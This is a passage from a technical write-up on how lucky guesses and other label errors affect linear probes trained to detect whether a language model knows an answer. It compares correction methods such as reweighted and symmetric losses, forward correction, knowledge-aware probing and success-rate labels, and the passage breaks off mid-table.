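Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove an equivalent result in terms of ranking errors. In the earlier example with a careless-error rate of 5%, 89 of the 700 correct answers were lucky, so g is about 13%. About 32 of the 300 wrong answers were careless errors, so h is about 11%. A clean score of 0.90 would fall to 0.81. There are only about a third as many careless errors as lucky guesses, but they do almost as much damage because the class of wrong answers is small.

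### What lucky guesses do to the trained probe

Lucky guesses in the training set have a different effect. Consider a difference-of-means probe, and let μ_K be the average activation for known answers and μ_W the average for wrong ones. Under the same assumption as before, the average for the correct class is (1 − g)μ_K + gμ_W. Subtracting μ_W gives

(1 − g)(μ_K − μ_W).

The difference between the class averages keeps its direction, but its length is multiplied by 1 − g. In the two-number example from the first section, the class averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference was (2, 0). If half the correct class is lucky guesses, its average moves to (2, 1) and the difference becomes (1, 0). Both vectors rank every activation in the same order.

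The boundary between the classes does move. The halfway point shifts from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1), so an activation of (1.8, 4) changes from the wrong side to the correct side. This change would not show up in AUROC, but a system that withholds answers on the wrong side of the boundary would now give this one.

The shorter difference is also harder to estimate from limited data. Averages contain random error, which falls with the square root of the number of examples. If g is 50%, the difference between the classes is half as long, so the random error must also halve to keep the direction equally accurate, which takes about four times the data. In general, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − g)², as in the last column of the table. Scott and Zhang (2020) prove an error bound in *Learning from Label Proportions* that depends on noise in the same way.

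Logistic regression has no such guarantee about direction, and it can also fit individual false labels. Kantamneni and colleagues normally trained on at most 1,024 examples, while each Gemma-2-9B activation contains 3,584 numbers. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually match every training label, including the false ones. A penalty on large weights limits this, but researchers normally choose its strength by validation accuracy. If the validation examples come from the same dataset, their labels contain lucky guesses too.

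A fall in AUROC can therefore mean that the probe is worse, that the test labels are worse, or both. Suppose g is 14% and there is plenty of training data. A difference-of-means probe trained on the contaminated labels would still score 0.90 on a clean test set but 0.84 on a contaminated one, a drop caused entirely by the test labels. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped only the training labels, so any fall in AUROC from the flipping reflects a worse probe. A researcher who splits one outcome-labelled dataset into training and test sets gets both a worse probe and a less accurate measurement of it.

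### Reweighted losses

The methods for learning from noisy labels change how the probe learns, and most of them leave the test set as it is. One approach changes the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss that clean labels would give. Scott and Zhang write this loss in terms of the contamination rates of the two classes. If only the correct class is contaminated, and p is the probe's probability that the model knows the answer, their formula reduces to the following:

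- a correct answer adds −ln p, divided by 1 − g;
- a wrong answer adds −ln(1 − p), minus g/(1 − g) times −ln p.

Training minimises the average loss over the correct class plus the average loss over the wrong class. At g = 14%, the loss for each correct answer counts 1.16 times as much as usual, and the loss for each wrong answer is its usual loss minus 0.16 times the loss it would have if it were labelled "correct".

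The loss on the correct class includes an unwanted contribution from lucky guesses, which training treats as known answers. Nobody can identify those guesses, but under the assumption above the wrong answers have the same activations, so the subtraction can use the wrong answers to calculate the average contribution and remove it. The correction for guessing likewise adjusts scores by subtracting a share of the wrong answers from the right ones.

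The subtracted term in this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a probe with enough weights can make its total loss arbitrarily negative by giving the wrong answers extremely low scores. The loss is correct on average for any fixed probe, but training can lower it by fitting the particular examples in the dataset.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

A related field studies datasets that contain confirmed examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Outcome labels fit this description if careless errors are rare, because wrong answers are then confirmed examples of not knowing, while correct answers are a mixture of known and guessed ones.

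The loss on the known answers is then

(average loss over the correct class − g × average loss over the wrong class)/(1 − g),

where both averages treat the answers as known. This is the reweighted loss again, in a different arrangement. The arrangement helps because the true value can't be negative. If the estimate falls below zero during training, the probe must be overfitting, and a common version of the method stops the estimate from going any lower. That removes the incentive to push scores towards minus infinity.

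Both methods require a value for g. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, point out that corrupted data alone can't determine the noise rates without restrictive assumptions. The share of correct answers whose activations look like those of wrong answers is only an upper limit on g, because the model may have known some of those answers even though they left little trace at the layer the probe uses. The number of answer options gives a separate estimate that doesn't depend on the activations.

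### Forward correction

Forward correction builds guessing into the probe's prediction and leaves the labels and weights unchanged. Let q be the probability that the model knows the answer, given its activation **x**. As in the correction for guessing, the model's probability of being right is q + (1 − q)c, which equals c + (1 − c)q. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a general formula for label noise that includes this one as a special case.

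With a logistic function for q, the formula becomes

P(correct given **x**) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + b)).

This has the same form as the three-parameter logistic curve from item response theory, with the probe's score in place of a(θ − b). Here, though, c need not be fitted, because the number of options determines it when guessing is blind.

Training has three steps:

1. Calculate q from the activation, as in ordinary logistic regression.
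2. Convert q into the probability of a correct answer using the formula above.
3. Compare that probability with the outcome label, and adjust **w** and b to reduce the loss.

Once training is finished, the probe reports q and ignores the conversion.

Suppose the probe gives q = 0.1 for a four-option question that the model got right. Ordinary logistic regression would add a loss of 2.30. Forward correction predicts a 32.5% chance of a correct answer, so the loss is 1.12. However low q falls, a correct answer can't add more than −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A lucky guess therefore has a limited effect on the weights, because the formula already includes a 25% chance of answering an unknown question correctly.

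If c is unknown but the chance of a correct answer rises with the score, the Isotron algorithm can learn both the curve and the direction. It alternates between adjusting the weights and fitting the best rising curve to the labels. Menon and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels most often near the boundary between the two digits. With 16% of the labels flipped, it did no better than a penalised linear regression. With 39% flipped, it was 88% accurate, compared with 83% for the regression.

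### Symmetric losses

Symmetric losses need no estimate of the noise rate. Let z be the probe's score if the label is "correct", and minus the score if the label is "wrong". A loss is symmetric if its values at z and −z add up to the same constant for every z. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric because these two values add up to 1.

To see why a symmetric loss helps, imagine a lucky guess and a failed guess with identical activations, both on questions the model didn't know. Their labels conflict, but under a symmetric loss the pair adds the same total whatever score the probe gives it, so it has no effect on training. Under the logistic loss, which isn't symmetric, the pair adds about 1.39 at a score of 0 but about 5.01 at a score of −5, so training pulls the score towards zero even though the model knew neither answer.

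Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that with a symmetric loss, the clean and contaminated versions of the AUROC objective have the same best solution. Other losses leave extra terms that can shift that solution. The proof for symmetric losses also covers the balanced error rate, which weights the two classes equally.

A symmetric loss that never goes below zero can't be convex (bowl-shaped), so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The scores also can't be turned back into probabilities. They can rank answers from least to most likely to be known, but they can't be used to tell whether a particular answer has, for example, an 80% chance of being known.

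One symmetric loss, 1 − z, avoids the first problem because it is a straight line. It has no lower bound, so the length of the weight vector must be capped. With equal weight on each class, the direction that minimises this loss is the difference of class means, which is why the simple difference-of-means probe keeps its direction when lucky guesses contaminate the training set. For a researcher who only needs a ranking and has enough data, using this probe may be the only correction needed.

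### Confident learning

Confident learning tries to find the individual false labels. For a probe, it would work as follows:

1. Split the examples into, say, four parts. Train a probe on three parts and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a probe that did not train on it.
2. Among the examples labelled "wrong", calculate the average predicted probability of "wrong". This is the threshold for that class. Do the same for "correct".
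3. Flag an answer labelled "correct" if its predicted probability of "wrong" is above the threshold for "wrong", and vice versa.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train a new probe on the rest.

Separate training runs help to find false labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers until they had fitted their false labels. In datasets where 8–58% of the labels were false, the classifiers' predictions disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels. Confident learning with four further training runs did much better. Across 11 noisy image datasets, 85% of the labels it flagged were false, and the number it flagged was 93% of the number that were false.

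Lucky guesses should be harder to find than mislabelled photographs, because a probe may separate known from unknown answers only roughly, while a picture of a cat labelled "dog" still shows a cat. If the scores of lucky guesses and wrong answers have the same distribution, only about half of the lucky guesses will score above the wrong-answer average, and the method would miss the rest. It would also remove known answers with unusual activations, such as answers to hard questions.

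Filtering the test set in this way would be a mistake. It removes the correct answers that the probe scores lowest, which raises the AUROC even if none of them was a lucky guess.

### When the error rate depends on the question

Most of these guarantees assume class-conditional noise, where every question the model answers by guessing has the same chance of a false label. If that chance varies between questions, the noise is instance-dependent, and a probe can learn to detect whatever makes a correct guess more likely.

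Suppose a dataset has 500 two-option questions and 500 four-option questions, and the model knows 40% of the answers in each group. The table shows what happens if it guesses blindly on the rest.

| Options | Known | Lucky | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 350 | 150 |
| 4 | 200 | 75 | 275 | 225 |
| Total | 400 | 225 | 625 | 375 |

Two-option questions make up 56% of the correct class and 40% of the wrong class. The difference of class means therefore contains 64% of the difference between known and unknown answers, plus 16% of the difference between two-option and four-option questions. If the activations of the two formats are four times as far apart as those of known and unknown answers, the two parts are equally large, and the probe detects question format as much as knowledge.

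A probe that detected only the format would have an AUROC of 0.58 on these outcome labels, although its true AUROC for knowledge would be 0.5. Correcting for the overall contamination rate of 36% would move the score further from the true value, to 0.625.

More data would not solve this. If a model has a 10% chance of knowing the answer to a two-option question, its chance of answering correctly is 55%. For a four-option question with a 30% chance of knowing, it is 47.5%. Even a perfect predictor of the labels would rank the two-option question higher, although the model is less likely to know its answer. Menon and colleagues show that some forms of instance-dependent noise change the ranking in this way and others don't. For example, the ranking stays correct if the chance of a lucky guess depends only on q, the chance that the model knows the answer, and never falls as q rises. Partial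 knowledge could produce that pattern, since a model that almost knows an answer can rule out more options.

The format problem is fairly easy to fix because the number of options is known. Forward correction can use c = 0.5 for one format and c = 0.25 for the other. Alternatively, researchers can calculate the difference of means within each format, average the results, and measure AUROC separately for each format. Unrecorded features, such as how tempting the wrong options are, are harder to correct for.

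Anderson and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose by replacing some of the training pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another. These examples had something in common, unlike randomly swapped labels, and they turned the steering vector towards the second behaviour. A robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of their class, generally helped when the two behaviours pointed in opposite directions. It was less reliable when they were similar, and in one case moved the vector further towards the unwanted behaviour. Lucky guesses on one type of question could likewise be hard to recognise as outliers.

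Misconceptions violate a different assumption, that lucky guesses resemble wrong answers in general. When a wrong answer comes from a strongly learned misconception, the model's activations may look more like those for a correct answer it has learned than those for a guess. Lucky guesses then resemble only some of the wrong answers, so subtracting the average loss over all wrong answers removes too much or too little.

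Forward correction can also give wrong estimates. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a group of four-option questions with nearly identical activations, and has misconceptions about the other 20%. It never guesses, so its accuracy is 80%. The correction treats the wrong answers as failed guesses and estimates the share it knows at only 73%.

### Why random flips are an imperfect substitute

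Random flips differ from lucky guesses in three ways that limit what the flip experiments can show about lucky guesses. First, flips contaminate both classes rather than just the correct one, so in this respect they overstate the harm. In a balanced dataset, flipping 14% of the test labels would lower the measured AUROC of a probe from a clean 0.90 to 0.79, whereas lucky guesses making up 14% of the correct class would lower it to 0.84. Flips would also shrink the difference between class means by 28%, compared with 14% for lucky guesses.

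Random flips also affect easy and hard questions equally, whereas lucky guesses occur only where the model lacks knowledge. Tests that use random flips can therefore understate the harm from lucky guesses. A probe can't predict which labels a researcher has flipped at random, but it may be able to predict which questions are easy to guess, and learn that instead.

Kantamneni and colleagues found real label errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sentence labelled grammatical was "An example of these substances be tobacco." When three large language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. The researchers trained several probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, a single-latent probe did best, and logistic regression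 did considerably worse than the 128-latent probe. With randomly flipped labels, logistic regression had held up at least as well as the 128-latent probe. The majority vote is also imperfect, but the result suggests that the best probe for random errors may not be the best for real ones.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) offers further evidence that the pattern of errors matters, though it tested prompts containing many labelled examples rather than probes. Labels generated by a language model always worked substantially better than randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. The researchers suspect that the generated labels agreed better with the model's own understanding of the task.

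The benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes versions of its training labels with 15% simulated noise, which allow a direct comparison of random and non-random errors. One version flips labels at random. Two others use labels from human annotators who disagreed with the final verdict, so the errors fall on examples that people found confusing.

The third difference is that flip experiments usually keep the test labels clean, while lucky guesses affect both training and test labels. To imitate lucky guesses more closely on four-option questions, a researcher could take questions whose answers the model demonstrably doesn't know, label a random quarter of them "correct", and leave the labels on known answers alone. Doing this in the training set alone, the test set alone, and then both would show how much of the fall in AUROC comes from a worse probe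 and how much from errors in the test labels.

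## Factual questions: separating what the model knew from what it got right

Blind guesses rarely succeed on open factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, because the model has no options to choose from. Outcome labels on these questions can still mislead a probe, because whether the model answers correctly depends mostly on whether it knows the answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 285 of them right. It also gets 7 of the other 700 right by luck. The correct class then has 292 answers, 285 of them known, and the wrong class has 708, only 15 of them known. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model knows the answer, and ignored the answer it gave, would have an AUROC of 0.98 on these labels. But it couldn't distinguish between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because it would give both the same score.

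The overlap is weaker in some tasks. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, and separately asked about the fact that rules out the wrong one and the fact that fits the right one. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly for 76% of items, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors, so most of its wrong answers did not come from missing facts.

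### The knowledge-aware probe

Gekhman and colleagues want a probe that judges the answer itself, so they train it on a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They call this knowledge-aware probing, and build each training pair as follows:

1. Ask the model a question with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Keep the question only if the answer exactly matches the key, and use that answer as the positive example.
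2. Sample 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, a setting that makes improbable tokens much more likely. A second language model grades them.
3. Pick one of the wrong answers at random as the negative example. If there are none, drop the question.

The probe is a logistic regression on the model's activation after it has read the question and an answer. It was trained on 2,000 questions, though 1,000 worked almost as well. About 200 other questions were used to choose the layer, and about 1,700 more to test the probe.

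Every question supplies one positive and one negative example, so whether the model knows the answer no longer predicts the label. Gekhman and colleagues also considered the common practice of pairing answers from the answer key with invented wrong ones. They rejected it because a model usually assigns invented answers a low probability, so the probe might learn to measure probability instead of correctness.

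Their own design doesn't fully remove that risk. The positive example is always the greedy answer, which is usually one of the model's most probable answers, while the negative example is sampled at high temperature. A probe could therefore separate many of the training pairs by probability alone.

### What the probe found

To test the probe, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added the correct answer if it had not come up. For each question, they paired the correct answers with the wrong ones and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. This fraction is like an AUROC calculated separately for each question, so a probe that only detected whether the model knew the answer could not do well on it.

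The probe did better than scores that use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to write the answer or to call it correct when asked. This held in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative improvement averaged 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts, which a probe that only measured probability could not have done.

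These results show that the knowledge-aware probe learned something about individual answers. Gekhman and colleagues did not train a probe on ordinary outcome labels for comparison, so the results don't show whether those labels would have worked less well.

Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to only 23.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may explain part of the gap. If a guess has a 1 in 500 chance of being right, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 guesses will be right.

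### Choosing questions that are hard to guess

Gekhman and colleagues started from 24 kinds of question and kept four, which ask for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. They left out questions about capitals, professions and languages because the answers are too easy to guess, for the same reasons as countries. They also left out questions about birthplaces because the answer could be a city, a region or a country.

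The correction for guessing shows why this choice matters. The table gives the calculated share of correct answers that are lucky at three accuracies. The first is the 21.2% that greedy decoding achieved on these four kinds of question. The other two are the lowest and highest that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report for questions about which country a city is in.

| Chance rate of a guess | Accuracy 21.2% | Accuracy 45.8% | Accuracy 80.3% |
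|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 20% | 93% | 30% | 6% |

When a model is usually wrong, it guesses so often that lucky guesses can make up much of the correct class, even if few guesses succeed. The first row corresponds to a blind pick among 200 countries. But a city's name often hints at its country. A model that has never come across Hungerford could still infer from the name that it is in the United Kingdom, in which case the last row may be closer to the truth.

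The four kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues kept are probably not equally safe from lucky guesses. Few people share a spouse, but a large record label represents many musicians, so naming a famous label will sometimes be right. The model could also get a lucky answer by copying from the question, as it may have done with "Volvo", which the grader accepted. This is less of a problem in the training set, where the greedy answer had to match the answer key exactly and the researchers had removed questions that contained the answer.

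A greedy answer can still be a lucky guess, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they are only assuming it reflects knowledge. If it is lucky, the training pair is two guesses, one of which happens to be right. Such pairs weaken the probe's signal, and they also push the probe towards measuring probability, because the greedy guess is usually the more probable of the two.

Asking each question several times would catch some of these cases. *HACK* (2025) collected one greedy answer and five sampled answers per question from three models. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models were right all six times on 31–35% of the questions, never right on 60–64%, and sometimes right on about 5%. So of the questions with a correct greedy answer, at most about 14% also had a wrong sampled answer. This check would miss a lucky guess that the model repeats every time.

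### Comparisons with other labels

No published experiment appears to train the same probe on both knowledge-aware and ordinary labels. The closest comparison, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026), uses a different labelling scheme. It adds the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trains a probe to predict whether that word fits. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer can't predict the label by itself.

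They trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two other sets without retraining. Each table cell gives the AUROC with their labels, then with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
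| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar question sets. Those trained on ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models, which suggests that ordinary labels let the probe learn cues specific to that set. However, the labels may not explain the whole difference, because the new probe reads the added word while the ordinary one reads the end of the answer.

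A neural network probe can also predict the labels without judging the answer, by combining the added word with another cue. For example, if the model usually answers correctly when it recognises the subject, the probe can predict that "True" fits whenever the subject is familiar. The labels still treat a lucky guess as an ordinary correct answer.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested more directly whether internal states reflect knowledge or correctness. They asked two models 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and recorded how much its predictions changed. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. Blocking his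 name would change that prediction much more than it would change a guess about someone the model has learned little about.

On Llama-3-8B, existing error-detection methods separated correct answers from weakly associated errors with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93, but from strongly associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.48–0.69. These methods therefore seem to detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which is close to what Gekhman and colleagues feared a probe would learn. Strongly associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the errors were sorted, but interventions on other parts of the model gave the same pattern.

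An overall score can hide this weakness. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 84% were weakly associated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on those and 0.60 on the rest would score 0.85 overall.

Cheang and colleagues counted every correct answer as a recalled fact and applied the attention test only to wrong answers. The test could also help find lucky guesses, because a correct answer that barely depends on the subject is unlikely to be a recalled fact about it. This would need a different threshold, because theirs is the average change for correct answers, and a substantial share of recalled facts probably fall below that.

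Researchers can also insert errors themselves to stop a probe from relying on whether a question is easy. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives a model two versions of the same multi-step problem, identical except that one contains a wrong answer to an earlier step. The label records which version the model saw, so luck can't affect it. But a probe trained this way learns from errors that researchers wrote, and the model may represent these differently from errors it makes itself.

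### Predicting correctness before the answer

The probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained reads only the question, so it can't compare two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues treat it as a failure if a probe detects whether the model knows the answer, but that is close to what this probe should detect.

They trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on other question sets, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained classifiers on a separate model's embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about what the tested model knows. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

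| Test questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, which means that much of what predicts success there is in the question itself. The probe was usually better on the other factual sets, which suggests that it also uses information about what the model knows. Neither worked well on the mathematics problems.

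Lucky guesses have probably done little harm to this probe's direction, because it is a difference of class means. They mainly increase the amount of data needed, and there was plenty, since about 2,560 questions gave the same performance as the full 48,540. Even if half the answers in the correct class were lucky guesses, four times as much data would be enough to compensate.

Lucky guesses affect the test scores more, but the scores also limit how many of the correct answers could have been lucky. If lucky guesses have the same activations as wrong answers, a probe can reach the measured AUROC of 0.88 on the city questions only if at most 24% of the correct answers were lucky. That rules out the most pessimistic figure in the earlier table for those models, but a substantial share of the correct answers could still be lucky.

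Birth years are also easier to guess than they seem. A model that knows only the decade in which a person was born has a one in ten chance of guessing the right year. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the lowest probe scores included the birth years of the actors Jim Carter and David Keith, while those with the highest included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The low-scoring answers could be lucky guesses, or facts that the model knew but that left little trace in its activations.

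Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong. On the whole, these questions had even lower scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Letting a model abstain also keeps some guesses out of the correct class.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice to limit guessing. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *LUMOS* how much difference that can make. They wrote questions about events after the release of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and kept only those that three sizes of the model each got wrong in all 11 attempts without answer options. With options, the same models got 33–44% of these questions right.

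If the models knew none of these answers, that accuracy is a direct measurement of the chance rate. It is well above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, and the largest model did best, perhaps because it could rule out more options. At 70% accuracy, a chance rate of 44% would mean that about a third of the correct answers were lucky, compared with 14% at a chance rate of 25%. But the models may have been able to infer some of the answers from earlier events, which would make the measured rate too high.

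### Familiar names

A model usually knows more about famous people and places than about obscure ones, so a probe can predict correctness from how familiar the names in a question are. *Masked by Consensus* measured how large this effect could be by reducing each question to its names and nouns and putting them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C." The researchers gave the model this sentence and trained a probe on the resulting activations to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

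The new probe can't tell what the question asked, but it recovered much of the original probe's performance above chance, averaged over three models:

- 53.7% on Mintaka;
- 75.0% on TriviaQA;
- 73.5% on HotpotQA.

If the original probe had an AUROC of 0.80, recovering 75% would mean reaching 0.725. The nouns also reveal the topic, so familiarity with the names may explain only part of the recovery. MATH, a set of competition problems, gave a similar result, and there words such as "eigenvalue" hint at the difficulty. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the reduced questions gave an AUROC of about 0.49, no better than chance.

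A model's familiarity with a subject is useful evidence about whether it knows a particular fact about that subject, but doesn't show that it does. Cheang and colleagues measured subjects' popularity by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were right and 94% were weakly associated errors. For the most popular group, 52% were right, 34% were weakly associated errors and 14% were strongly associated errors. A probe that relies on familiarity will therefore miss many of the errors about popular subjects.

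Lucky guesses should have the opposite distribution. Suppose the weakly associated errors are all failed guesses, and 1% of guesses succeed. About 19% of the correct answers about the least popular subjects would then be lucky, compared with 0.7% for the most popular. A familiarity probe would give those lucky answers low scores. Evaluating the probe against outcome labels would count these scores as errors, even though they correctly indicate that the model didn't know the answers.

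*Masked by Consensus* also tested whether a model's activations contain information about its correctness that another model's activations lack. On the full question sets, a probe on another model's activations usually did about as well, because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. *Masked by Consensus* then compared the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, probes on the model's own activations did slightly better, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score.

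Lucky guesses should be more common among these disagreements than in the full sets, because when neither model knows the answer, one correct guess is much more likely than two. The extra lucky guesses would lower every probe's score on the disagreements, which may be one reason the advantage looks so small.

### A third class for statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two classes has to label a statement true or false even when the model knows nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third class, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They wrote true and false statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. For the third class, they used invented names that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

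Their probe, called sAwMIL, looks at every token in a statement instead of only the last one. Training has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier for one class, such as "true", to find the tokens that best distinguish it from the other two.
2. Label the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only if they are in the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all the other tokens as negative, and train a new linear classifier on them.
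3. Repeat this for the other two classes, and combine the three scores into probabilities.
4. Use held-out examples to turn the scores into sets of plausible labels that contain the dataset's label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This is called conformal prediction.

On 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-class probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, even when the researchers let them abstain. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to subjects outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a statement can score low on both.

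This doesn't show that the probe would class a lucky guess as "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for treating facts about the world as a record of what the model knows, citing a false statement about the city of Bissau, which a model may never have come across. But their own true and false labels also come from reference databases. A true statement about a real town that the model has never come across is labelled "true", so the probe learns to treat it like a known fact. The conformal guarantee doesn't help, because it concerns the dataset's labels, not the model's knowledge.

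The invented statements also differ from lucky guesses in that both names in "Staakess is located in Marbate" are unfamiliar, while a lucky guess joins a real subject to a real answer. The probe might recognise a guess about an unknown town, but it is less likely to recognise a guess about whom a famous person married, where the subject is familiar and only one fact is missing.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recommend testing the "neither" class on more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training. The questions that Ye and colleagues collected would suit this test. Researchers could turn the correct answers into statements and count how many the probe labels "neither" and how many it labels "true". The second count would measure how often the probe mislabels a correct statement as one that the model knows.

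## Repeated sampling: replacing one outcome with a success rate

Sampling several answers to the same question often shows whether a model knows the answer or is guessing, which a single correct answer can't show. Over many attempts, a model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the answer is right almost every time. Researchers can therefore sample many answers to each question and use the fraction that are correct, called the success rate, as the label.

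### From P(IK) to success-rate labels

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers per question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

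Under the logistic loss, those copies add −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 20/30. Training therefore pulls the prediction towards the success rate instead of towards 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the extra output that predicts P(IK), so their predictor is not strictly a probe, but the same labels would work for one. On TriviaQA, the predictor for their largest model separated questions with success rates above 50% from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86.

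A success rate measures how often the model is right, for whatever reason. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 picks integers at random and is right about 75% of the time. Taking more samples would give a more precise estimate of that rate but would not lower it.

The same is true of multiple choice. One blind guess among four options produces a label of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average of 30 independent guesses will usually be between 0.17 and 0.33. Averaging removes most of the randomness from the label but leaves the chance rate c. We can remove that too by applying the correction for guessing, (success rate − c)/(1 − c), to each question. With four options, a success rate of 0.25 becomes 0, 0.85 becomes 0.8, and 1 stays 1.

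### Probes trained on success rates

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict success rates on competition mathematics problems from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. They sampled 50 answers per problem from two Qwen2.5-Math models, but only five per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, a larger OpenAI model, because of the expense.

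The probes were scored by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the words of the problem.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.40 | 0.25 |

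The activations therefore contain information about the model's chances of success that the problem's wording alone doesn't provide. Probes trained to predict how hard human students found the same problems reached much higher correlations, 0.83–0.87. Noisy labels may explain part of that gap. Five answers per problem allow only six possible success rates, and models that solve more problems have more of them tied at five out of five. But sampling 50 answers per problem raised the correlation for the model's own success rate only to 0.64, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

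Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on three yes-or-no labels: whether a single greedy answer was right, whether the most common of five answers was right, and whether at least one of five was right. These probes had AUROCs of 0.64–0.91. They conclude that yes-or-no success is easier to predict than the success rate. But AUROC and Spearman correlation are on different scales, and the two sets of results come from different problems, so the results don't show which kind of label trains a better probe. A direct test would be to train one probe on single outcomes and another on success rates for the same questions, then score both against success rates from fresh samples.

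The choice of yes-or-no label matters a great deal when guesses can succeed. The next table gives the calculated probability that a four-option question receives a positive label, assuming independent attempts. In the last column, the model knows the answer but makes a careless error 5% of the time.

| Condition for a positive label | Model guesses blindly | Model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
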